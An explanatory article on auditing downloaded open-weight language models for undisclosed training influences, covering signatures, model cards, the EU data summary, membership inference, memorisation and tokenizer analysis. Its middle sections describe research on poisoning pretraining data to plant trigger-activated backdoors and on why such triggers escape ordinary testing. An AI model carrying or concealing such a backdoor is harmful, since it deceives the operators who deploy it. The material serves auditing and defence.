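# Model integrity in self-hosted AI: auditing the training choices inherited with a downloaded model

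## What a downloaded model is and what running it yourself leaves unknown

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, usually without the data and code that produced them. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The best-known open-weight models are language models, which take in text and produce text. Companies use them to answer customers, summarise documents and write software. Self-hosting means running such a model on hardware controlled by the organisation that uses it.

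An organisation that hosts a model itself keeps its data on its own systems, but it still inherits whatever the developer put into the model during training. That may include a political slant, a gap in knowledge or, in the worst case, a deliberately planted behaviour. Model integrity is the degree to which a model's behaviour is free of undisclosed influences from those who trained or altered it. An audit for model integrity usually has to start from the finished model because the auditor cannot see the training process.

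Businesses already depend on these models. In November 2026, two US House committees, including Homeland Security, published an investigation of three American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. According to the news agency IANS's account of the findings, *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), such models help the rental platform Airbnb handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on one from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model.

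Figures for the wider market are rougher. Le Monde Informatique's *IA en entreprise* (2026) reported that the open-weight share of traffic on Databricks' commercial platform rose from 7.3% in July 2026 to 30.9% in early November. The figure measures tokens, the words and word fragments in which models process text, so a few heavy users could account for much of the rise. It also covers only models that Databricks hosts, so the customers using them are not self-hosting in the strict sense. VentureBeat's *VB Pulse AI Infrastructure and Compute Report* (2026), a survey of organisations with 100 or more employees, found that 27% of those that answered could not say with confidence which of their models were open-weight.

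### How developers make a language model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the developer feeds the model an enormous amount of text, much of it from the public web. The model predicts the next token of a passage, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more probable. Over billions of predictions, the weights come to encode grammar, facts, habits of argument and anything else that helps predict the text, including its errors and prejudices. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) followed a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, which came to 260 billion tokens for a model with 13 billion parameters, more text than anyone reads before training.

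Developers filter some material out of the training data before training. This data filtering ranges from removing spam to removing whole subjects, such as how to make biological weapons. Some developers have reported investigating filters for harmful content, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, but the details of their methods and how well those methods work are not public.

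A model fresh from pretraining continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Fine-tuning, which is further training that changes a trained model's behavior, turns it into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) built several small models from scratch, based on a published recipe, and fine-tuned them in three steps. They trained each model to imitate example conversations, then on pairs of answers in which one counted as better, and finally on tasks whose results a program could check. Somebody has to choose the examples and decide which answer is better, and those choices shape what the assistant will and won't do.

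Anyone who downloads a model can fine-tune it further and publish the result under a new name. The model that a fine-tuned version is built from is called its base model. A model that has been fine-tuned by several developers in turn carries the choices of everyone who worked on it, including the original developer.

### What the download contains

A language model consists of weights, which Microsoft describes as large tables of numbers, and the code that runs them. A typical download also includes a licence, some settings and a page of documentation. The weights are unlabelled, and an engineer can read every one without finding an entry that corresponds to a refusal or an opinion, because each behaviour depends on many weights at once.

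Models described as "open" are released with different sets of components, and in May 2026 the G7's digital ministers (2026) proposed four labels to distinguish them. All four labels cover the weights and the code needed to run them.

| Label | Training code | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source AI with Open Data | Included | Included in full | Open source |
| Open Source AI | Included | Included, or described in detail where sharing is legally or technically impossible | Open source |
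| Open Weights AI | Not required | Not required | Open source |
| Weights Available AI | Not required | Not required | Restricts use, for example by purpose or region |

People often use "open-weight" for both Open Weights AI and Weights Available AI. The licence matters to a company's lawyers, but an auditor is more concerned with the training code and training data, which most releases don't include. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the account of training data that the standard definition of open source AI requires. Complete releases do exist. Mozilla mentions a public consortium in Switzerland that published a national model with its data and training code.

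When data and code are missing, "upstream development decisions become the defaults downstream", according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. The article also reports that about 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. A questionable choice by one popular developer can therefore end up in thousands of products.

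### What self-hosting removes and what it leaves

A company that uses a model as a remote service sends its prompts and documents to someone else's computers. Self-hosting ends that. According to IANS, the House committees acknowledged that a company running a Chinese model on American servers is much less likely to pass its users' data directly to China. The protection is weaker if the company lets the model run commands or reach the internet, because a planted behaviour could then use those permissions.

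Self-hosting also prevents unannounced changes to the model. The operator of a remote service can replace or retrain a model without changing its name, so a customer's test results from March may not hold in June. A downloaded file stays the same until the organisation replaces it, so an auditor can repeat a test months later on exactly the same model.

The residual risk, the risk that remains after a protective measure, is everything already in the weights. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and its partner committee wrote that a company that brings in a model "also brings in the influence of those who developed and trained it". They were arguing against dependence on China, but the point applies to developers in any country.

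An attacker can hide malware in model files so that loading the model runs the attacker's program. Microsoft treats this as a familiar software problem, with malware scanners and ordinary security practice as the first line of defence. Malware scanners can't find a behaviour learned in training, because the weights contain no malicious program, only numbers that make certain outputs likely in certain circumstances. Checking file integrity doesn't reveal such behaviour either, because a digital signature confirms only that the downloaded file is the one the developer published, and the published model may itself be biased.

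### Four things a model can inherit

Some inherited traits come from the training data and were not intended by the developer. A model has little information about subjects its training text barely covered, and it reproduces that text's biases. Outsiders can exploit this. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers added public discussion favouring one of two entities to the training data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, preferred that entity 55.3% of the time when trained on clean data and 73.9% when the planted discussion made up 0.1% of the tokens. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap to 56.5% for the clean model and 63.9% for the poisoned one. In the larger models, with 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters, less than 15% of the shift survived fine-tuning. All these models are tiny by commercial standards,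 so the percentages are a poor guide to the size of the effect in a model a business would use.

Omissions from data filtering are harder to notice, because nothing in the model's answers shows that material is missing. A user who asks about a filtered subject may get a vague or mistaken answer that looks like an ordinary gap in the model's knowledge. The omission can also be hard to reverse with further training. The UK AI Security Institute and its research partners found that removing harmful material before training can be more than ten times as effective as defences added afterwards at resisting attempts to train the harmful ability back in. That resistance is the purpose of filtering out dangerous knowledge, but it would also make it harder for a user to restore information about a political event or medical controversy that a developer had filtered out.

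Refusals and opinions come mostly from fine-tuning. A flat refusal is easy to see, but an opinion can be much less obvious when it takes the form of emphasis, a missing counterargument or a warmer tone towards one side. The Institute warns that training on a few dozen examples can remove safeguards of this kind in minutes. A copy from a third party may therefore refuse different things from the original, so an auditor cannot assume that the original developer is responsible for what the model now declines to discuss.

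Backdoors are the most serious case. A hidden behaviour is one that ordinary use and testing rarely reveal. It is a backdoor if someone added it on purpose and it appears only in response to a trigger, such as a phrase, topic or situation. The person responsible could be the developer, someone who altered the model later, or an outsider whose text the developer collected from the web without knowing what it was.

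Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models of every size they tested, though 100 were not. They pretrained 72 models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, using a harmless backdoor that made a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and for the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents were only 0.00016% of the training tokens. This counts against the earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training text, which had made an attack by an outsider seem unlikely for large models.

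Gibberish is a simple behaviour to plant, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive realistic fine-tuning. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Hu and colleagues have since shown that a behaviour planted in pretraining can survive clean fine-tuning in models of up to 4 billion parameters without showing up in tests on clean inputs. However, their main runs used a much larger share of planted text, 0.1%. The researchers in both cases built their own models, so the results don't show how many published models contain a backdoor.

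### What an auditor can examine

How much of this an auditor can find depends on their access to the model. An auditor who can only query the model is limited to black-box tests, which means sending inputs and judging the outputs. A customer of a remote service is normally in this position.

An organisation that has downloaded the weights can also run white-box tests, which examine the weights or the activations (the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input). It can modify the model too and observe how its behaviour changes. The UK AI Security Institute recommends audits with full access because input-output testing can't measure the risks that arise when someone modifies a model. The Institute is mainly concerned about misuse by others, but a company can use the same access to check what it has inherited.

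An auditor who can get the base model can compare it with the downloaded one. Where their answers differ, the later fine-tuning is the likely cause. The comparison won't reveal anything that was already in the base model, because both models will have it. The auditor also has to know which model is the base, and Cursor's users did not know this until an outsider worked it out.

Training data would be the most direct evidence, since the auditor could search it for missing subjects or suspicious documents, but it is also what developers most often withhold. Even a complete copy would take a lot of work to search. In the experiment by Souly and colleagues, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model.

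### What a clean test shows

Suppose an auditor runs a series of tests and the model passes all of them. If the model fails on a fraction *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* independent tests all come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual convention is to find the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%, which gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

After 30 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 9.5%, so the model could still be failing on one input in eleven. After 3,000 clean tests, the bound falls to about 0.1%. Unless the number of tests is very small, the bound is approximately 3 divided by that number.

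The calculation depends on conditions that are easy to break. The tests have to be independent, and 3,000 rewordings of one question are not independent. The auditor has to recognise failures, which is hard when the model leaves out a fact that the auditor doesn't know either. Most importantly, the bound applies only to inputs like those tested. A company that tests the model on a sample of its real customer service questions gets reliable evidence about how it handles those questions, but learns very little about how it would handle a legal contract or a question in Turkish.

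That last condition is decisive for a backdoor. A model that misbehaves only after one particular three-token phrase will pass 3,000 ordinary tests, and the 0.1% bound will be correct, because the model fails on almost no ordinary inputs. Trying phrases at random is hopeless. A realistic vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10^14, three-token sequences. An auditor who tried a thousand every second would need nearly 4,000 years to try them all, and 3,000 random guesses would have about one chance in 42 billion of including the right one.

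Real triggers may be even harder to find, since a trigger can be longer than three tokens or can be a topic with no fixed wording. Auditors who have the weights therefore look inside the model for signs that would narrow the search, and theorists have asked whether a careful attacker could avoid leaving such signs.

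## What developers, hosts and file signatures disclose

Before running any tests, an auditor can collect the signature on a model's files, the developer's description of its training, any summary the law requires, and statements from cloud companies that offer the same model. This evidence is easy to get, and some of it is very reliable, but the most reliable part concerns the files rather than the training.

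### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from the contents of a file. SHA-256, a common method, produces 64 characters for a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a developer publishes the hash of its model, anyone can recompute it from the downloaded copy, and a match shows that the copy is identical to the developer's file.

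A hash on a web page doesn't prove who put it there, because an attacker who swaps the model can swap the hash beside it. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys. The publisher signs with a private key that it keeps secret, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, set out a common format for signing AI models, developed under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). It works as follows:

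1. The publisher's software computes a hash for every file in the release, including the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
2. The software lists the files with their hashes in a manifest and signs the whole list.
3. The user's software checks the signature and confirms that the signer is the one the user expected.
4. It then recomputes the hash of each file on disk and compares it with the manifest. A single mismatch makes the check fail.

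Private keys can leak, and a thief can then sign malicious files in the publisher's name. Sigstore, a signing service that works with this format, uses short-lived keys. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, the signer proves its identity through an existing login system and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signature and certificate go into a log, where a company can spot a rogue employee releasing models in its name. Users still have to specify whose signature they expect, since a stranger can also produce a valid one.

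NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its own catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes a prototype that automatically signs each model in the uploader's name on Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets. A signature made at upload ties the file to an account, but someone could have altered the file between training and upload. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI, therefore recommends signing as early as possible.

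A signature doesn't show what a model learned, even if the developer signs the model as soon as training ends. Suppose a developer trains two versions of a model, one on all its data and one on the same data without any documents about a political scandal. The developer can sign both, and both will pass signature verification. Their hashes will differ, but an auditor can't learn anything from the difference, because changing one insignificant bit would also produce an unrelated hash. The Coalition for Secure AI acknowledges that signing does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, which depend on the training process and data.

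A publisher can also sign statements about a model, for example that it was trained on a certain dataset or reached a certain test score. The signature proves who made the statement and that nobody has edited it since, but not that the statement is true. A user who discovers a false one can only stop trusting the signer. When the format appeared, Maruseac and colleagues listed data sources among the details they still hoped to add. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that Sigstore's signatures on model files do not cover the provenance of training data.

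Checking the signature is still worth the few minutes it takes, because it ties the audit to an exact set of files. Many popular downloads are copies whose weights a third party has rounded to save memory. These copies have different hashes, and test results for the original may not apply to them.

### Model cards and the transparency index

The main document about training is usually the model card, a page that the developer publishes with the weights. A typical card describes the model's size, languages, intended uses and benchmark scores, and sometimes includes a few sentences on the training data. Some developers also publish a longer technical report. No industry rule specifies what either document must contain, and even large companies do not always publish a report. Meta, for example, did not release one for Llama 4, its flagship open-weight model (Stanford University, 2025).

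The best systematic comparison is an annual index that began in 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Twenty of these concern training data. They cover the five largest sources of each kind of data, the languages and subjects in the data, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. Three of the twenty would be the most useful to an auditor looking for deliberate omissions. They cover which methods the developer used to turn raw data into training data, why it used them, and how it carried them out.

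The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, though part of the fall may be because the team made the indicators stricter. Training data was among the most opaque subjects. On the 34 indicators for what goes into building a model, including data, computing power and code, the average company earned 9.2 points.

Developers that published their models' weights did not reliably publish information about those models. IBM, which releases its Granite models openly, scored 95 on Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the highest score in the index's history. The project's summary page lists DeepSeek at 32 points and Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, at 26. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta averaged 30, and businesses are much more likely to run their models than IBM's.

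Some of the gap may reflect how much effort companies put into reporting. DeepSeek and Alibaba did not submit reports, so the researchers compiled theirs from public documents, and companies that wrote their own generally scored considerably higher. But Meta submitted a report and still finished in the bottom half. The index also measures only whether a company discloses something, so a developer that openly described a heavily censored dataset would still earn the points.

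*Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a Just Security commentary that calls for US restrictions on Chinese models, argues that American developers publish extensive documentation and Chinese developers do not. The index only weakly supports this. US companies scored higher on average, but mostly because they disclosed more about how people use their models. Disclosures about training data accounted for little of the difference.

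The scores cover flagship models as of May 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3, and developers have released many models since. NVIDIA, Microsoft and Cohere were among the developers that declined to take part. The list of indicators is therefore more useful than the scores for a model downloaded in late 2026. An auditor can check the model card against the 20 data questions and note which ones the developer left unanswered.

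### The EU's training-data summary

The EU's AI Act requires developers that have brought a general-purpose model to the EU market since August 2025 to publish a summary of the content used to train it. Developers of older models have until August 2027. The European Commission's template asks for the approximate size of the training data, the names of large public datasets, and the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains by volume, and smaller ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also disclose whether they trained on licensed material, their users' data or text generated by other AI models.

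An auditor can use the list of domains to decide where to test. If a company wants a model to answer questions about Turkish politics, and the list contains one pro-government newspaper and no independent ones, that subject deserves extra testing. But the list doesn't show how much of each site the developer kept, so a newspaper could appear on it even if the developer discarded half its articles. The template requires the developer to describe how it removed illegal content, but describing the removal of anything else is optional.

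The Act normally requires developers to prepare technical documentation for regulators and a separate set for companies that build on the model. Both must cover where the data came from and how the developer curated it. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence are exempt from both duties, unless the model is capable enough for the law to treat it as a systemic risk. They must still publish the summary and have a copyright policy. A company that buys access to a closed model may therefore be entitled to a description of its data curation, while one that downloads an open model may get only the public summary.

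### OLMo, a model released with its data

OLMo is a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation. The institute publishes the weights, the pretraining and fine-tuning data, the training code and many checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. Wan and colleagues scored only companies, so their index excludes OLMo, but an auditor can do much more with a complete release like this than with a partial one.

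| Question | Weights alone | OLMo's full release |
|---|---|---|
| Did the training text cover a subject? | Guess from the model's answers | Search the text and count the documents |
| Did filtering remove a subject? | Guess from gaps in the answers | Read the filtering code and run it on sample documents |
| Does a phrase in an answer appear in the training text? | No direct way to check | Trace it with OLMoTrace |
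| When did a behaviour appear? | Compare with the base model, if available | Test the checkpoints in order |
| Did a suspected trigger appear in training? | No direct way to check | Search for it |

OLMoTrace is the institute's tool for connecting an answer to the training data. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that also occur word for word in the training text, keeps the most distinctive ones, and retrieves documents that contain them. It then ranks the documents by relevance to the whole exchange. A prebuilt index lets the tool finish in seconds, even with trillions of tokens of training text. If OLMo makes a strange claim about a company, an auditor can see whether the wording came from a news report, a forum post or a fine-tuning example.

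A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, because the model may have learned the same claim from many paraphrases that the tool doesn't find. The tool also can't detect omissions, since a missing fact leaves no words to trace, so the auditor has to think of the subject first and then search the data for it.

The full training data wouldn't by itself expose an unknown backdoor, because a few hundred poisoned documents would be very hard to notice among billions. It helps more once another test has produced a suspicious phrase, because the auditor can then search for documents that pair the phrase with odd behaviour. Most open-weight models are released without their full training data, so the auditor couldn't confirm the suspicion this way.

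The published data may not be what the developer used. Retraining the whole model to find out would be extremely expensive. An auditor could more cheaply resume training from one checkpoint with the published data and see whether the result comes close to the next checkpoint, although small numerical differences between machines would probably prevent an exact match.

### What cloud hosts have tested

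A large cloud company may not have reviewed every model it offers. Microsoft's catalogue contains more than 1,900 models. Microsoft reviews those it sells directly, using its own standards. The vast majority come from partners and the community and are "typically validated by providers themselves".

Microsoft's *Safety evaluations transparency note* states that models outside the directly sold class, including open models from Hugging Face, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft". Microsoft has not evaluated Anthropic's closed models either, so whether it evaluates a model depends on the commercial arrangement, not on openness or country of origin. Microsoft advises customers to run their own risk and safety evaluations in either case.

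Just Security reads this wording as a retreat from Microsoft's announcement in early 2025 that it had tested DeepSeek-R1, and reads the disclaimer as covering open-weight Chinese models in general. The disclaimer doesn't mention Chinese models, so a customer has to check which class a particular model belongs to. The commentary's point that other hosts have committed to little is better supported. It reports that Amazon and Google have never publicly claimed to have specifically tested any Chinese model.

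When Microsoft does test a model, it looks mainly for security problems. It scans its highest-visibility models for malware, known vulnerabilities and signs of tampering with the model's components. It also lists "backdoor detection", but its examples are arbitrary code execution and network calls, which are typical of malicious software. A learned habit of praising one supplier would involve neither. For DeepSeek-R1, experts also examined the source code, and red teams (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) tried to make the model misbehave. Microsoft's post doesn't give the results of this review. Microsoft acknowledges that no scan catches everything and advises customers to base their trust above all on their view of the model's provider, which doesn't help a company that doubts the provider.

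Microsoft's evaluation tools for customers have a similar gap, since a model could pass all their tests while leaving out one side of every territorial dispute. The tools use one AI model to write hostile prompts and another to grade the answers for hateful, sexual or violent content, encouragement of self-harm, copyrighted text, and susceptibility to jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's restrictions. Microsoft warns that the tools work best in English, cover only some demographic groups and are not meant for any other purpose.

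### Whether a model without its data is open

The open-source community has argued for years about how much of this a developer should have to release. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, completed a definition for AI in 2024. Like the G7's "Open Source AI" label, this definition allows developers who can't share their training data to describe it in detail instead.

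Critics think the compromise gives up the main benefit of open source. *Turning Open Source AI Insecurity up to 11 with RC1*, a post on the Initiative's forum about a late draft of the definition, argues that nobody can be confident in a model from a little-known developer without inspecting its training data. The post compares such models to old freeware, which people could run for free without ever seeing the source code. On this view, the weights are like a compiled program and the data is part of the source. A description of the data is a poor substitute, because a developer who planted something in the data would be unlikely to mention it.

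Defenders of the definition argue that the law may let a developer train on copyrighted articles or medical records but not republish them, so a strict rule would confine open-source AI to models trained on freely shareable text. They also dispute the comparison with compiled programs, because programmers rarely modify a compiled program directly, while people often modify models by fine-tuning the weights, which doesn't require the original data.

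The defenders have a good case on the freedom to use and change a model. For auditing, the critics are right that a description can't replace the data, because nobody can search a description for a poisoned document or for anything the developer chose not to mention. Their argument is weaker where it exempts well-known developers. The forum post accepts that businesses can deploy models from companies such as Meta and Mistral, partly because so many people use them that certain vulnerabilities would be found. Wide use does expose common faults, but millions of people could use a model for years without typing a trigger that only an attacker knows.

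Developers also withhold more than data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2025) calls for openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights. A developer with a legal reason to keep its training text private could still publish its filtering rules, fine-tuning instructions and the tests it ran before release. If it publishes none of these, an auditor has to try to reconstruct them from the model.

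## Inferring training data, filtering and ancestry from the model

An auditor can use the traces that training leaves in a model to infer choices the developer didn't disclose. A language model tends to predict text from its training data slightly better than other text, it can sometimes reproduce whole passages, and its weights resemble those of the model it started from. Researchers have studied the small advantage in prediction most, but it is one of the weakest traces for ordinary web text.

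### Membership inference

Membership inference means deciding whether a particular text was in a model's training data without seeing that data. In the definition given in *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), the auditor computes a score for the text from the model's outputs and classifies the text as training data if the score reaches a threshold. The score depends on the probabilities the model gives to each token, which anyone with the weights can compute.

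The simplest score uses the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens:

loss = −(1/*n*) × the sum of ln *P*(token | all earlier tokens)

If the model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.1, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39 + 0.69 + 2.30)/4, or about 1.27. A low loss counts as evidence that the text was in the training data.

Unfortunately, some text is easy for any model to predict. The Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, corrects for this with a set of comparison models. Some of them train on the text and some don't, and the auditor checks which group the suspect model's loss fits better:

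ratio = probability density of the observed loss among models that saw the text / density among models that didn't

Comparison models can change which of two texts seems more likely to have been in the training data. Suppose the suspect model has a loss of 0.90 on a standard licence notice and 2.30 on a local news report. Loss alone would favour the notice. Suppose also that comparison models average 0.85 on the notice if they saw it in training and 0.90 if they didn't, while the averages for the news report are 2.30 and 2.50. If the losses in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.10, the suspect model's loss on the notice is 0.88 times as likely if it saw the notice as if it didn't. The same ratio for the news report is 7.4, so the report is more likely to have been in the training data. But if only one in a hundred candidate texts was in the training data, a ratio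 of 7.4 raises the probability for the report from 1% to only about 7%.

Another correction divides the loss by the size of the text after ordinary file compression, since repetitive text compresses well. It needs no comparison models and takes much less compute.

### How accurate membership inference is

Researchers usually report the AUC, the probability that a method scores a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect method gives 1.

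For years, carefully controlled tests of whether a language model had been trained on a given text did barely better than guessing. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *CheckMIABench* for Pythia, an older family of models with public training data. They took a mid-training checkpoint of each model and compared text it had already been trained on with text that came later in the same shuffled sequence. Six published methods scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. With the threshold set to wrongly flag 1% of the later text, the methods caught between 0.6% and 2.5% of the text already used in training.

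LiRA does better, but no ordinary auditor could afford it. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) pretrained more than 4,000 models of between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. With 128 comparison models and a normal single pass through the data, the best AUC was 0.699, and the largest model's was only 0.553. Half of the candidate texts were members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores, 287 were not members, so even the most confident accusations were often wrong. An auditor of a commercial model would also have to guess the training recipe for the comparison models.

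The most relevant figures for current downloads come from Shi and colleagues, who tested 18 methods on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters. They matched members and non-members by wording and, where they could, by date and quality. Two methods, including the simple compression method, reached the best overall AUC of 0.68. The better methods averaged about 0.9 on two collections of school mathematics problems, but 0.62 on general web pages and 0.50 on academic papers. An auditor therefore has a fair chance of detecting that a model was trained on a mathematics test used to evaluate it, but a much lower chance of determining whether it was trained on a particular news article.

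### The problem of comparing texts from different dates

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of about 0.8, but they had compared old texts with new ones. A popular test set used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members. Wang and colleagues describe a classifier that other researchers later built, which counted words and did not use a language model. It recognised 94.7% of the members while wrongly flagging 5% of the non-members, far better than the best published method on that test set. Membership inference had appeared to work on that test set mainly because the members and non-members differed in age.

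Web text changes over time. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that newer documents in three large training collections tend to be longer, and that topics and grammar drift. When Shi and colleagues stopped matching their texts, AUCs rose for some methods and fell for others, by as much as 0.42, so an auditor can't correct them by subtracting a standard amount.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model was trained on a newspaper's coverage of a political scandal. The newspaper's more recent articles are useless for comparison. Articles on other subjects from the same month would be better, but their vocabulary differs, and the auditor doesn't know which of them the developer used.

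*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that such tests can't normally prove that a model was trained on a specific text, because without known non-members nobody can calculate how often a test makes false accusations. One exception is a canary, a random string that a publisher adds to its text before the developer collects it. If the publisher picked the string at random from 1,000 possibilities, a model that wasn't trained on it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of having its lowest loss on that string. An auditor who arrives after training can't plant a canary, but can use another exception, which is extracting the text itself from the model.

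### Extracting memorised text

A model that recites a long and distinctive passage almost certainly trained on it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, looked for such passages with 200 books and 14 models. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and computed the probability *p* that it would continue with exactly the next 50:

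*p* = *P*(token 51 | tokens 1–50) × *P*(token 52 | tokens 1–51) × … × *P*(token 100 | tokens 1–99)

This probability is normally tiny. Even a model that gave each correct token a probability of 90% would reproduce the whole 50-token passage only about 0.5% of the time (0.9^50 ≈ 0.005). The team counted a passage as extracted if *p* was at least 0.1%, a level that text almost never reaches unless the model has memorised it. They repeated the measurement every ten characters throughout each book.

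Most of the models had not memorised most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was an exception for a few titles, and it produced a nearly perfect copy of the first Harry Potter novel when prompted with the opening words.

Extraction shows that the words were in the training data but not where the developer got them. A famous paragraph could have come from the book, a review or a page of quotations, whereas a whole chapter has fewer likely sources. The passage also has to be distinctive, because a model can complete a common legal disclaimer without having memorised any one document. The base model, if available, is better for this test because chat models tend to reply to a passage instead of continuing it.

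A failed extraction is weak evidence that a text was not in the training data. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 texts that LiRA had correctly identified as members of the training data. Even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

### What the tokenizer reveals

An auditor can learn about the overall mix of languages and sources in the training data from the tokenizer, which comes with every open-weight model. Most developers build the tokenizer with byte-pair encoding. This procedure starts with single bytes, roughly equivalent to letters, and finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text. It merges that pair into one token, then counts again and repeats. The finished tokenizer contains the full list of merges in order.

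Hayase, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Data Mixture Inference*, realised that each merge puts a limit on the possible proportions. Suppose the sample contains only English and computer code. The pair *th* occurs 20 times per thousand bytes in English and 4 times in code, while a semicolon followed by a line break occurs 10 times in code and never in English. If the tokenizer merged *th* first, the English share *a* must satisfy:

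20*a* + 4(1 − *a*) ≥ 10(1 − *a*)

English therefore makes up at least 23% of the sample. Another merge might show that it makes up at most 30%. The method collects a huge number of these inequalities and finds the proportions that come closest to satisfying them all.

On tokenizers built from known mixtures of 112 languages, the typical error was about 0.01 percentage points per language. It was a little over one percentage point on mixtures of five kinds of English text, such as books and web pages, which share most of their vocabulary. When the method was applied to released tokenizers, the estimated non-English share was 47% for Mistral NeMo. For the original Llama, the estimated shares of Chinese, Arabic and Hindi were each 0.0%, which is a useful warning for anyone planning to use that model in those languages.

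The estimate describes the text used to train the tokenizer, which may differ from the text used to train the model. Hayase and colleagues estimated that books made up 23% of the training sample for Llama's tokenizer, but Meta reported 4.5% for the model's training data. Developers also reuse tokenizers. The first 100,000 merges in Llama 3's list are copied from the tokenizer for OpenAI's GPT-3.5, so they reflect OpenAI's data rather than Meta's. The method is also too coarse to detect that a political subject is missing from the training data, because removing a few thousand news reports would hardly change how often letters occur together.

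An auditor can also estimate when the training data ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025) looks for dates when a model's knowledge drops, and often finds several, corresponding to different phases of training. Checking these dates before testing for omissions helps avoid mistaking a recent event for a censored one.

### Knowledge that is absent and knowledge that is withheld

A model that can't answer questions about a subject may never have learned the material, or it may have learned it and then been fine-tuned to suppress the answers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) created both conditions in *Deep Ignorance*, so their experiments are the best available guide to telling them apart.

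A team led by EleutherAI trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. One model trained on all the data, while others trained on data without documents about biology relevant to weapons. According to EleutherAI's blog post *Deep Ignorance*, the filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list of about 6,000 specialist terms. The strictest version removed all flagged documents, which were 8.42% of those used in pretraining. Milder versions used a small classifier to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

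The team wanted a model that had learned the material but couldn't normally use it, so they applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. Circuit breaking is a form of fine-tuning that scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject.

The filter worked, with little visible effect on other knowledge. On one set of biology questions, where guessing would score about 25%, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the strictly filtered one 24.4%. The score on a broad test of other knowledge fell only from 44.9% to 43.2%. An auditor who looked only at general benchmarks would probably not notice that one document in twelve had been filtered out.

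The two kinds of ignorance looked similar at first, but further tests separated them:

| Test | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the questions directly | Scores poorly | Scores poorly |
| Include a passage containing the answer | Comes close to the unfiltered model | Still scores poorly |
| Fine-tune on unrelated Wikipedia text | No improvement | Knowledge soon returns |
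| Fine-tune on 305 million tokens of relevant papers | Improves but stays below the unfiltered model | Soon matches the unfiltered model |

Fine-tuning on unrelated text is the most informative of these tests because it can't teach the missing facts. If a model begins to answer questions about a banned book after training on articles that never mention it, the information must already have been in the model. The test requires some engineering work, so it makes sense to first try prompts designed to draw out censored facts. If fine-tuning doesn't bring the knowledge back, that is weaker evidence that it was absent, since another method of suppression might survive fine-tuning.

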